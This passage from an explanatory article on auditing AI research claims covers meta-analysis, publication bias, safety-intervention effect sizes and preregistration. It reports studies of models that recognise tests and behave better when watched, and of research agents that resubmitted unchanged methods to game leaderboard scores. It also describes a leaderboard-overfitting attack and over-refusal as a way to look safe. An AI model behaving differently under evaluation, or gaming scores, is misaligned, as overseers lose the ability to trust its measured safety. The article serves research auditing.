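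An ordinary linear probe, which can use all the activations, scored 0.999 on the new prompts. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Probes that used a single SAE feature did worse. Those that used five or more nearly closed the gap, but they transferred to the new prompts less well than the linear probe, though the team had expected them to transfer better. The SAE's reconstruction also lost some information. A probe trained on the reconstructed activations scored 0.048 lower on the new prompts than one trained on the originals. Training the SAE further on chat data reduced the difference to 0.039.

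The team gave basic SAE research a lower priority. It said the probing results alone wouldn't have justified this, and pointed to other groups' disappointing results. But it did find SAEs useful for checking its data. One feature responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless prompts contained questions. Removing such clues probably also helped the linear probe, so the comparison slightly understates what the SAE contributed.

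Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment doesn't test whether SAEs find the right concepts. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce a better classifier, and he doesn't count a linear probe used only for classification as interpretability. He sees more promise in tasks where nobody has suitable labelled data, such as removing a classifier's reliance on gender. But he acknowledged that deleting gendered words had worked well on the task he had used to show this, which made it weaker evidence.

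Marks is right that the result is weak evidence about whether the features are real. The test was also too easy to reveal an advantage, because no method can noticeably improve on a score of 0.999. The result is better evidence about whether a company that wants to detect harmful requests should build an SAE first.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes with ordinary methods on many datasets. SAE probes sometimes won on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement. The team had wanted SAEs to win, but reports in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that promising results kept disappearing once it found a strong baseline. If it had stopped earlier, or published only the results from datasets where SAEs won, SAEs would have looked successful to readers.

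SAEs have also had mixed results at steering, which means changing a model's activations so that its answers include a chosen concept. In *AxBench* (2025), Wu and colleagues found that even simple baselines steered better than SAEs. In *Steering LLMs?* (2026), Jørgensen and Hansen argued that this result underestimated SAEs. When they used labelled examples to choose and describe the features, SAEs performed nearly as well on the same benchmark as LoRA, a way of retraining a model that takes little compute.

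This suggests that part of the earlier failure came from choosing or labelling the features badly, much as a badly tuned baseline can make a new optimiser look better than it is. But their method also gives SAEs more help than before. A fair comparison would let the rival methods use the same labelled examples and score all of them on new prompts. A meta-analyst would have to record how each study chose its features, because the two sets of steering results don't measure the same thing.

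The DeepMind team posted its negative results on a forum as a set of "snippets" that it didn't think suitable for a paper. A meta-analyst who searched only journals and conference proceedings would have missed them.

### A small meta-analysis that would be feasible

No meta-analysis of interpretability findings appears to exist, although *The Dead Salmons* calls for such analyses. The existing comparisons of trained and random networks would be hard to pool because there are only a handful, far fewer than the ten or so studies needed for an asymmetry test, and because Heap and colleagues plot their scores without listing the values.

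The smallest useful project would probably be a set of new experiments measuring only how much higher interpretability scores are for trained networks than for untrained ones.

1. List the open language models for which researchers have published SAEs, and draw ten at random.
2. For each model, train one SAE on the real network and one on each of three randomised copies, all with the same settings.
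3. Score 200 random features from each SAE, using the same language model and instructions throughout.
4. Subtract the average score of the random copies from the score of the real network, and pool the ten differences with a random-effects analysis.
5. Publish every score, whatever the result.

If scores vary between features with a standard deviation of 0.15, each difference would have a standard error of about 0.012, plus any variation between training runs. If the true differences vary between models with a standard deviation of 0.03, the pooled difference would have a standard error of about 0.010, small enough to distinguish a gain of 0.05 from zero. Korznikov's team needed about 12 hours on one processor to train each SAE, so training 40 would take about 20 days at that rate, and longer for larger models.

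This would show how much of a typical interpretability score comes from training, but not how many disappointing analyses researchers left out of their papers. A team could estimate that separately by randomly sampling published claims and retesting each one on new texts. Any drop in scores would reflect both the selection of lucky results and differences between the texts, so the team would also have to test some of the features on fresh texts from the original source.

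## Can the reported effects of safety interventions be audited this way?

These methods can only partly audit the reported effects of safety interventions. The effects are easy to put on a common scale, because studies usually count a model's harmful or deceptive responses before and after the intervention. But Egger's test gives false alarms when harmful responses become rare. A model may also behave better only because it recognises that it is being tested, and a funnel plot would not show this. Nobody appears to have published a meta-analysis of safety interventions.

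### Turning harmful responses into an effect size

Suppose a model complies with 20 of 100 harmful requests, and with 10 of 100 after extra training. The odds of a harmful response fall from 20/80 to 10/90. The usual effect size is the log odds ratio, and Woolf's method gives its standard error:

log odds ratio = ln[(a/b) / (c/d)]

SE = √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)

a and b are the numbers of harmful and harmless responses after the intervention, and c and d are the same counts before it. A negative result means fewer harmful responses. The formulas fail if any count is zero, so medical researchers often add 0.5 to all four counts, as *Adjuvant Radiotherapy for Upper Tract Urothelial Carcinoma* did. Every row of the table includes this correction so that the rows are comparable. Without it, the fall from 20 to 10 would give −0.81 with a standard error of 0.42.

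| Harmful responses after (20 before) | Log odds ratio | Standard error | Change in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.34 | 0.37 | −5 | 5.4 |
| 10 | −0.79 | 0.41 | −10 | 5.0 |
| 5 | −1.49 | 0.50 | −15 | 4.6 |
| 2 | −2.31 | 0.69 | −18 | 4.2 |
| 0 | −3.94 | 1.44 | −20 | 4.0 |

All five studies are the same size and none is missing, yet the largest log odds ratios also have the largest standard errors. The term 1/a causes this by rising from 0.06 in the top row to 2 in the bottom one. Egger's test gives an intercept of −4.0, about four times its standard error (P = 0.03), so an analyst might conclude that less favourable results are missing. PET, which uses the same regression line, would estimate a true effect of +0.86, meaning that the interventions more than double the odds of a harmful response, although all five reduced them.

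It is not unusual in medicine to add 0.5 where a count is zero and then run Egger's test on log odds ratios, as *Feeding Neonates and Infants Prior to Surgery for Congenital Heart Defects* did. Measuring effects in percentage points instead doesn't solve the problem, because the largest effects then look the most precise.

Roger Harbord and colleagues proposed an alternative in 2006. Their test compares the number of harmful responses after the intervention with the number expected if it had done nothing. For the fall from 20 to 10, there are 30 harmful responses in total, so 15 would be expected in each group and the difference, Z, is −5. Its variance by chance, V, is 6.4. The test then fits

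Z/√V = a + b × √V

and checks whether the intercept, a, differs from zero. It doesn't need the added 0.5, and it weakens the link between effect and precision. The equivalent standard error rises only from 0.40 for the fall to 10 to 0.47 for the fall to 0. But it calculates V as though the intervention had no effect, so it works best when effects are small. Here the effects are large, and Harbord's test finds even clearer asymmetry than Egger's.

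Jaime Peters and colleagues proposed a test, also in 2006, that replaces the standard error with the inverse of the total sample size. Sample size doesn't depend on how rare an outcome is, so this test avoids that error. But it needs studies of different sizes, and all five studies here have 200 responses. Papers that use the same benchmark will often have this problem.

Analysts can also misread these tests. *Understanding the heterogeneous effect of microcredit access on agricultural technology adoption* reported P values of 0.25 and 0.82 from the two tests and concluded that the studies it analyzed had publication bias, but P values that high mean the tests found no clear asymmetry.

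Safety researchers often give the same prompts to both versions of a model, but Woolf's formula treats the two sets of responses as independent. If 20 prompts produce harmful responses before the intervention and 10 do afterward, the unpaired calculation gives P = 0.055. An exact paired test gives P = 0.002 if 10 prompts stopped producing harmful responses and none started, but P = 0.04 if 15 stopped and five started. A meta-analyst therefore needs the result for each prompt.

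### Who decides what is harmful?

The number of harmful responses also depends on the scoring rule. *SafeInt* (2025) tested its proposed defence against jailbreaks on two models and five kinds of attack. It took 50 prompts from each of two collections and scored the responses in two ways, by looking for words typical of a refusal and by using an AI judge. This design allows up to 40 before-and-after comparisons, and an author could feature the most favourable. Even zero harmful responses to 50 prompts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

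The rule used to score responses can determine whether an effect appears. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured how different wordings of harmful requests changed the behaviour of 35 openly available models. Among 140 comparisons, an AI judge found 21 significant effects, while a keyword search found one.

Retests have found some published defences much weaker than reported, but AI judges make their own errors. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), the judge refused to grade 240 of 8,003 responses, mostly after attacks that had succeeded. Counting those refusals as harmless would have understated the attack success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for each defence.

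A model can also achieve a low rate of harmful responses by refusing every request. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) therefore measures both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. A meta-analysis would need to include an intervention's effect on both rates, since pooling only the first would favour interventions that make models refuse harmless requests too.

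Some summary scores don't guard against this. R-Judge is a benchmark in which models read records of an AI agent's actions and label them safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that answering "unsafe" every time would score 0.690. Five of the 21 models they tested scored lower, even though all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent.

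### When the model recognises the test

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), models are increasingly likely to identify certain tasks as tests and behave differently in them. Companies and governments rely partly on such tests to make decisions about releasing models.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported on training designed to stop models from acting covertly. The trained models acted covertly much less often in tests. They also recognised more often that they were being tested, and the researchers warned that this might explain part of the improvement.

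Safety training could lower a model's measured rate of harmful responses just by making the model better at recognising tests. Suppose a model responds harmfully to 20% of prompts when it doesn't recognise a test and 10% when it does. Before training it recognises 10% of the prompts as tests, and afterwards 60%. The measured rate falls from 19% to 14%, although the model behaves exactly as before in both situations. Its harmful rate in ordinary use would still be 20%. Adding more prompts would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

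Nobody knows how often this happens, but several experiments show that it is a realistic worry. Nayan and colleagues asked 37 open models to tell test conversations from real ones, and 24 did better than chance. The best had a 71% chance of rating a random test conversation as more likely to be a test than a random real one, compared with 82% for people. Some of this ability was probably sensitivity to format. When the prompts' format no longer matched their purpose, the score of one version of Google's Gemma 2 fell from 68% to 51%, which is close to guessing.

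The team also gave 35 models 200 harmful requests with different framings. The models complied with an average of 18.0% of the requests in their original wording, and 13.2% when the prompt added that a grader would assess the response. The log odds ratio is −0.37, nearly half that of a cut from 20 harmful responses in 100 to 10. As a control, the team repeated identical prompts from a set of 120 harmless ones. The results differed by an average of only 0.14 points, so noise in the procedure is unlikely to explain the drop in compliance.

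However, compliance fell further, to 12.2%, when the prompt stressed that the situation was real. The models may simply have become more cautious whenever a prompt emphasised consequences. The experiment therefore shows that prompt wording can produce what looks like the effect of an intervention, but not that these models behave well mainly because they think they are being graded.

*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) describes a more direct experiment. When a model had written in its reasoning that it was probably facing a safety test, the researchers either kept or cut that sentence and let the model continue. Among continuations that didn't mention a test again, keeping the sentence raised refusals by 3.9 points (P = 0.0009).

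That comparison selects continuations by what the model did after the cut, which can introduce bias. Across all continuations, the model refused 74.6% of the time with the sentence and 73.5% without it, a gap of about one point. But this gap could understate the sentence's effect, because after the researchers cut the sentence, the model raised the idea of a test again in 69% of continuations.

Other researchers have tried to suppress a model's recognition of tests by intervening inside the network. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) identified the 5,000 neurons whose activity differed most between sentences in which a model mentioned a test and the rest of its reasoning. Holding those neurons at their ordinary values nearly eliminated such mentions. In one model, QwQ-32B, it also reduced refusals.

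The missing statements explained only 4% to 10% of that reduction. About half came from the neurons' direct contribution to refusal. The team recovered that much by preserving this contribution while still suppressing the statements. Earlier experiments that suppressed test recognition and saw fewer refusals may therefore have partly switched off refusal itself, so a meta-analyst shouldn't attribute the whole change to test recognition.

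A model may recognise a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found an internal distinction between tests and ordinary use in all six open models it examined.

Training can also unintentionally change how often a model recognizes tests. Feng and colleagues compared three training stages of OLMo 3, an openly available model, and found that it mentioned tests much more often after the last stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Comparing harmful responses before and after such a stage would not separate any improvement in safety from the change in recognition.

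More realistic tests are a better remedy than a statistical correction. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a test environment that models couldn't reliably distinguish from real use. But when asked, the models could still tell alignment tests from harmless real work by the tasks themselves. Researchers can at least report how often a model mentions being tested before and after an intervention, though this will miss cases where the model recognizes a test without saying so.

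### Is the score measuring safety or general ability?

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether a developer could raise its safety scores simply by building a more capable model. They combined 12 ability benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 26 chat models. This score was the weighted sum that captured the most variation between models, about 71% of the total. They then calculated the rank correlation between capability and each safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer. These are some of the results:

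| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising ethical considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups equally | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting harmful requests | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

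Around half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. For comparison, the ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other.

A strong negative correlation creates the opposite risk, because an intervention that merely damages a model's knowledge would improve its WMDP score. A meta-analyst should therefore check for changes in ability whether the correlation is positive or negative.

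But a correlation across models doesn't show how an intervention on one model works. If researchers train a single model and its general ability stays the same, a rise in its ETHICS score can't come from greater ability. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that some scores can be used to compare methods on one model but are misleading across models. They object that researchers often ignore such limits in later work, and prefer benchmarks that separate safety from ability by design. Their study, which they call a meta-analysis of safety benchmarks, doesn't pool the effects of any interventions.

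Later results make the relationship look less consistent. Wang and colleagues tested whether models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The correlation between capability and good behaviour was −0.44 across 21 models, but −0.16 across 40 after they added newer ones. The correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks rose from 0.08 to 0.34. Neither change was statistically clear, so these correlations are uncertain. They also depend on the test.

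Small sets of models can produce strong correlations by chance. The same team at first found an apparent trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm, a benchmark that gives agents harmful tasks. The correlation was −0.64 across seven models but 0.02 across 18. When the team drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. A team that stopped at seven models could have published the trade-off as a finding.

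AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so an incompetent model can score well. Researchers who want to distinguish safety from ability should report refusals and failures separately.

Newer models aren't reliably safer. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) ran older and newer models from nine product families through the same 40 scenarios. Misbehaviour fell in five families and rose in the other four.

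### The best of about 150 methods

A reported intervention may also be the best result of a long search. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, disclosed such a search in unusual detail. They used AI agents, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, to devise training methods against ten failures, including deception and sycophancy. For each method, an agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored it on three to five benchmarks. The score was the fraction of the gap that the method closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one.

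The team compared the agents' best methods with ideas from 28 human researchers, and acknowledged that the agents' figure was biased upwards because it was the best of about 150. If 150 methods were equally good and had independent errors, the winner's curse would raise the best score by roughly 2.6 standard errors. That would be around nine points with four benchmarks of 200 questions each, an untrained model scoring 50% and trained models scoring about 65%. The real excess is probably smaller, since the methods differed in quality and were tested on the same questions. The team also doesn't treat the comparison as direct, because the human researchers couldn't refine their ideas after seeing a score.

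The team did test the winners on fresh data. For each of the ten failures, it hid one benchmark from the agents, and the method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on that benchmark. This is good evidence that the methods worked, because the hidden scores played no part in choosing them.

The team then used the hidden benchmark to choose which leading methods to test further, so its scores for those methods were now subject to selection bias. For a final check, the team used Petri, which had played no part in the choice. In Petri, an AI auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. The chosen methods beat the untrained models for almost every failure and conversation length.

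The fresh tests support the claim that the methods reduce these failures, but they can't be used to correct the size of the original scores because they measure different things. The final check is also missing from a further experiment, in which Claude Sonnet 5 searched for ways to train an early version of Opus 4.8. It tried more than 50 solutions and optimised the Petri score, which is also the score the team reports. The winner's 65%, compared with 72% for the released model, is therefore the best of more than 50 results.

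A monitoring program and a second AI review identified cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods that the agents proposed across all the experiments, and the team excluded those methods. In 26 of these cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. One such resubmission reached the top three on its leaderboard, though the method was already effective.

The team's check for lost ability was also weak. A method failed only if the trained model's confidence interval on an ability benchmark was entirely below the untrained model's, so a drop of about 11 points could pass. Scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell for all ten reported methods, though no single drop was large enough to fail the check. If falls and rises were equally likely, ten falls out of ten would have a two-sided P value of 0.002. The ten results share the same prompts and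 some of the same starting models, so this evidence is weaker than it would be if they were independent, but it still shows how combining results can reveal a loss that separate tests miss.

### What do developers disclose?

Chen and colleagues reported how many methods their agents tried. Developers' reports on their own models can be much harder to use. In *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google states that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reach any of Google's "Critical Capability Levels", the thresholds at which Google considers a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. These levels covered weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, machine learning research and deceptive alignment (a model hiding goals that conflict with its developers').

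Google also disclosed findings that were not reassuring. The report mentions a significant increase in some capabilities, including help with cyberattacks, and a plan to test more often. In the machine learning tests, the model's average was below the human baseline, but its best attempts beat the best expert solutions in two cases.

A meta-analyst can't pool a verdict that a model stayed below a threshold, because it has no effect size or standard error. Selective reporting would also favour low scores here instead of the usual high ones, because a developer that wants to release a model benefits from a low score on a test of dangerous abilities. It might report an average when the best attempt is more relevant, or stop looking for prompts that bring out the ability. Google's summary gives no evidence that the company did this, and it includes the unfavourable best attempts.

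Developers seem to be disclosing less about their models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores them on this disclosure, and *Frontier Lag* (2026), citing that year's AI Index, reports that the average score fell from 58 to 40. Changes in the Transparency Index's criteria or in the companies it covers could explain some of the fall. The lower scores don't show that developers are hiding unfavourable safety results, but publishing less makes it harder for outsiders to check whether they are.

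Outsiders could count Meta's private variants on Chatbot Arena only because the models were answering the public's questions. If a company tries 50 safety methods on its own computers and publishes one, outsiders can't count the other 49 this way.

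## What would researchers have to record for an audit to work?

Researchers would have to file their plans before seeing any results, then record the score of every model, method and run they tried. An auditor would then know how many attempts produced the published successes. Tests for publication bias can only estimate that number from the published results.

Suppose a lab publishes five results that are significant at the 5% level. If it ran only five tests, this is strong evidence. If it ran 100 tests of methods that do nothing, luck alone would produce about five such results. The published papers would look the same in both cases. An auditor would therefore need a list of every test, which the lab filed with somebody else before running them, because the lab could leave the other 95 out of a list it wrote afterwards.

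Knowing how many comparisons were planned also helps when some results are missing. Suppose a registry lists 20 planned comparisons, and the 12 published ones report an average gain of 2.0 points. If the other eight gained nothing, the average across all 20 is 1.2 points. If they each lost a point, it is 0.8. For antidepressants, the regulator's files contained the missing results as well as the number of trials.

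Registration doesn't prevent bad measurements or invented data. A team can register a comparison with a badly tuned baseline, follow the plan exactly and still report a misleading gain.

### Heart trials and registered reports

The best-known evidence that registration matters comes from medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

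Selective reporting might explain the change. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If their teams had been free to present that outcome as the main result, between 48% and 56% of the later trials would have looked successful, about the same as before. Unpublished trials probably don't explain the change, because large NHLBI trials nearly always get published.

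But Kaplan and Irvin say that this comparison over time can't show that registration caused the change. Ordinary heart care also improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and the NHLBI became more involved in running the trials. The registry opened only in 2000, after 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding, so many teams must have registered partway through.

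The outcomes being measured changed too. Ten of the 17 early successes were on measures such as blood pressure, weight or the state of an artery, which are easier to improve than the number of heart attacks or deaths. But this doesn't explain the whole drop, because among trials whose main outcome was death or an event such as a stroke, roughly seven of 14 early ones succeeded, compared with one of 21 later ones.

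Registered reports go further than registration because a journal reviews the question and methods and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported each paper's first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

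Authors choose whether to use registered reports, and they may choose them for ideas they already doubt, which could account for some of the gap. Registration without advance acceptance may also do much less. Psychologists matched 193 preregistered studies, excluding registered reports, with 193 similar unregistered ones and found almost identical shares of positive results (69% and 68%). This is a reason to expect more from a journal's commitment to publish than from a filed plan alone, but it doesn't show that preregistration is useless, because the psychologists counted results somewhat differently in the two groups.

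### Why a filed plan is weak for work on language models

A researcher can use a language model before preregistering a study of it, so they can try 50 prompts, pick the one that gives the desired answer, and then preregister that prompt. A drug trial is different because its data don't exist when the researchers register it.

In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency to guess close to a number one has just seen. The versions differed in the model, prompt, questions and treatment of outliers, among other things. Depending on these choices, the results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could have picked three models that all showed anchoring and presented them as a robustness check.

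Vaccaro proposes a registration form for such experiments. Researchers would give the exact model version and the full text of every prompt, and say in advance how they will treat refusals. They would list every model they plan to test and report the results for each. They would also disclose how many prompts and models they tried while developing the experiment, and declare that they haven't started collecting the final data.

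The economist John Horton and colleagues doubted in 2023 that preregistration is much use when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments need it more, because they make it so easy to try many variations. Vaccaro is right about the danger, but preregistration still relies on honesty, because a reader can't check how many prompts a researcher tried before filling in the form. Publishing the code doesn't solve this, since it normally contains only the version that worked.

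### Registering for a model that doesn't exist yet

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, have a cleverer solution, which is to make the final data unavailable again:

1. The researcher develops the prompts, settings and statistical test on current models.
2. The researcher preregisters all of these, with a rule that says which future models are eligible.
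3. The researcher waits for a company to release an eligible model.
4. The researcher runs the registered analysis on the first one and reports the result.

The rule for choosing models has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply. It might specify the model families, a maximum price, and the share of unusable answers above which researchers reject a model.

To test the idea, the team gave 20 models two tasks in which any effect would be false. One was to identify AI-written peer reviews among 100 from 2020, before such tools were widely available. The other was to read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and say which day had fewer calories, when neither day was lower on average. The team tried 11 configurations (combinations of prompt and settings) on each model and counted a configuration as a successful hack if the model called at least 3% of the reviews AI-written or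 picked the second day at least 53% of the time.

| Task | Successful hacks | Failed on the next model | Hack rate on the next model | Hack rate across all usable results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (74%) | 26% | 12% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (73%) | 27% | 24% |

The last column, calculated from the scores in the paper, shows how much a researcher would gain from a dishonest search. In the diary task, a configuration that had worked on one model was barely more likely than any other to work on the next model. In the review task, it was about twice as likely as any other, so some of the bias persisted.

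The team also followed its own protocol. It registered the experiment on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Seven configurations had hacked the previous model, and six of them failed on Grok. With only seven cases, the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from about 49% to 97%.

However, the thresholds were low. A fair coin tossed 100 times has a 31% chance of landing heads at least 53 times, so many of the diary hacks were probably noise. A hack would need 59% to pass a conventional test at the 5% level, and only two of the 44 did. The experiment is therefore good evidence that small, lucky shifts don't carry over, but it provides little evidence about large ones.

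Thomas and colleagues tried several ways of beating the protocol. At least 60% of the hacks still failed when the researcher registered either the configuration with the highest score on the latest model or the one that had worked most often so far. When all the models came from one company, at least half failed, though some of these samples were very small. The protocol also detected real effects about as often as repeating the measurement on the same model did. A researcher who registered on a random day would have waited a median of 10.3 days for the next model.

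A researcher could still privately register several plans and publish only the one that works. If each plan independently has a 27% chance of a false success, five plans give about an 80% chance of at least one. Some registries block near-duplicates or make every plan public after a delay, which would help if readers looked. A bias that all models share would also carry over to the next model.

The protocol suits claims that should hold for models in general, such as "this prompting method improves accuracy". It can't establish whether a particular model is safe to release, because the next model is a different product. Answering that question requires new test data instead of a new model.

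### What each kind of claim needs

| Claim | Decide in advance | Keep and publish |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier accuracy | Who is eligible, how to choose features, how to split the data | Every classifier tried, its prediction for each person, and its accuracy on people recruited after it was final |
| Benchmark gain | The benchmarks, the baselines and an equal tuning budget for each method | Every candidate and random seed, the score on each question, and the version of the benchmark |
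| Interpretability result | Which layers, features, metrics and prompts to search | All the scores from the search, the same search on randomised networks, and results on new texts |
| Effect of a safety intervention | The prompts, the scoring rule and the tests of general ability | Every method tried, each response before and after, and results on tests that played no part in the search |

Scores on individual questions are probably the most useful record for the effort of keeping them. A meta-analyst can use them to calculate the standard error of a gain without guessing how strongly two models' results are correlated. If a company kept them for all its variants, nobody would need to assume a correlation to draw a sensitivity curve. They also take up very little space, since the full record for 27 variants on the 1,319 questions of GSM8K is about 36,000 ones and zeros. The models' full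 answers take more room, but others can use them to mark the test again if the answer key turns out to be wrong.

Researchers can also easily select among seeds. If a team runs ten seeds and reports the average of the best three, it gains about 0.85 points when scores have a standard deviation of 0.8. Choosing the seed numbers in advance and reporting every run, including those that crashed, removes this advantage.

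Each score should also link to the exact version of the benchmark used. When the benchmark's owner corrects some questions, readers can then find the results that need to be recalculated. Now they often have to infer the version from the paper's date.

*Aegix Pulse* (2026), which describes a system for writing personalised content, shows that a small team can keep such a log. The team fixed its test data, scoring rules and stopping criteria before the formal experiment. It also limited how many times it could modify the system and kept every failed attempt. But outsiders have to trust that the developer's log is complete, so it is much better for the organisation that runs the test to keep the log, provided that nobody can take the test elsewhere.

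### Limiting what a test set gives away

Whoever runs the test can also limit what developers learn from it. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on an ordinary leaderboard for yes-or-no questions. The attacker submits many sets of random answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each question. The combined answers score well on the leaderboard, although the attacker has learned nothing that would help on other questions.

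Their defence, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the developer's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Suppose the best error rate so far is 20% and the margin is one point. A submission with 19.6% errors gets "20%" back, so the developer can't tell that it was slightly better. A submission with 18.7% errors gets "19%" because the Ladder also rounds scores.

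In the worst case, an ordinary leaderboard's error grows in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test questions. The Ladder's error grows no faster than (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). With 4,000 questions, increasing the number of submissions from 100 to 10,000 multiplies the first expression by ten and raises the second by 11%.

A practical version sets the margin at one standard error of the difference between the two submissions, which is hard to reach on a small benchmark. If a new model and the previous best disagreed on six of 30 problems, the new one would have to be right on at least five of the six. A smaller lead would be weak evidence that the new model is better, though developers may find the requirement frustrating.

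Blum and Hardt reran 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle competition, and the Ladder's rankings were nearly the same as the originals. This shows that the method does little harm, but it doesn't show much benefit because the competition had little overfitting.

The Ladder is also weaker against people with several accounts, since each account receives its own feedback. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

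*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes a related method, the reusable holdout. The analyst can see the training data but not the test data. For each query, a program compares the results on the two sets. If they roughly agree, it returns only the training result. If they don't, it returns the test result with random noise added, which uses up part of a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering and the organiser needs new test data, which may be cheap for arithmetic problems but very expensive for brain scans.

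### Who does any of this?

Adoption of preregistration is patchy. *Reproducibility* (2025) reports that AI research venues don't require it, and argues that they should. The paper acknowledges that preregistration can add to researchers' stress and lengthen their projects, though those who have used it generally recommend it. Vaccaro's proposal appeared at ICML in 2026, but accepting the paper doesn't commit the conference to the policy.

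Vaccaro also argues that fixed plans need not discourage unexpected discoveries, because researchers could still explore and depart from their plans as long as they said so. Timing is a more practical obstacle to registered reports, because a conference with a single annual deadline would have to review each project twice, before and after the experiments.

Protected test sets have a longer history. By 2015, Kaggle was ranking contestants on hidden data and limiting how often they could submit. Elsewhere the practice is mostly partial. NeurIPS's checklist covers error bars, for example, but readers can't tell from an error bar on the winning model how many others the team tried.

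LMArena is in the best position to disclose more, because it ran the private tests on Chatbot Arena and doesn't have to rely on developers' logs. It could publish only the number of variants tested for each released model, which would be enough for a Bonferroni correction. Companies could reasonably object that publishing the scores of unreleased models would expose their plans, but the number of variants would reveal much less.
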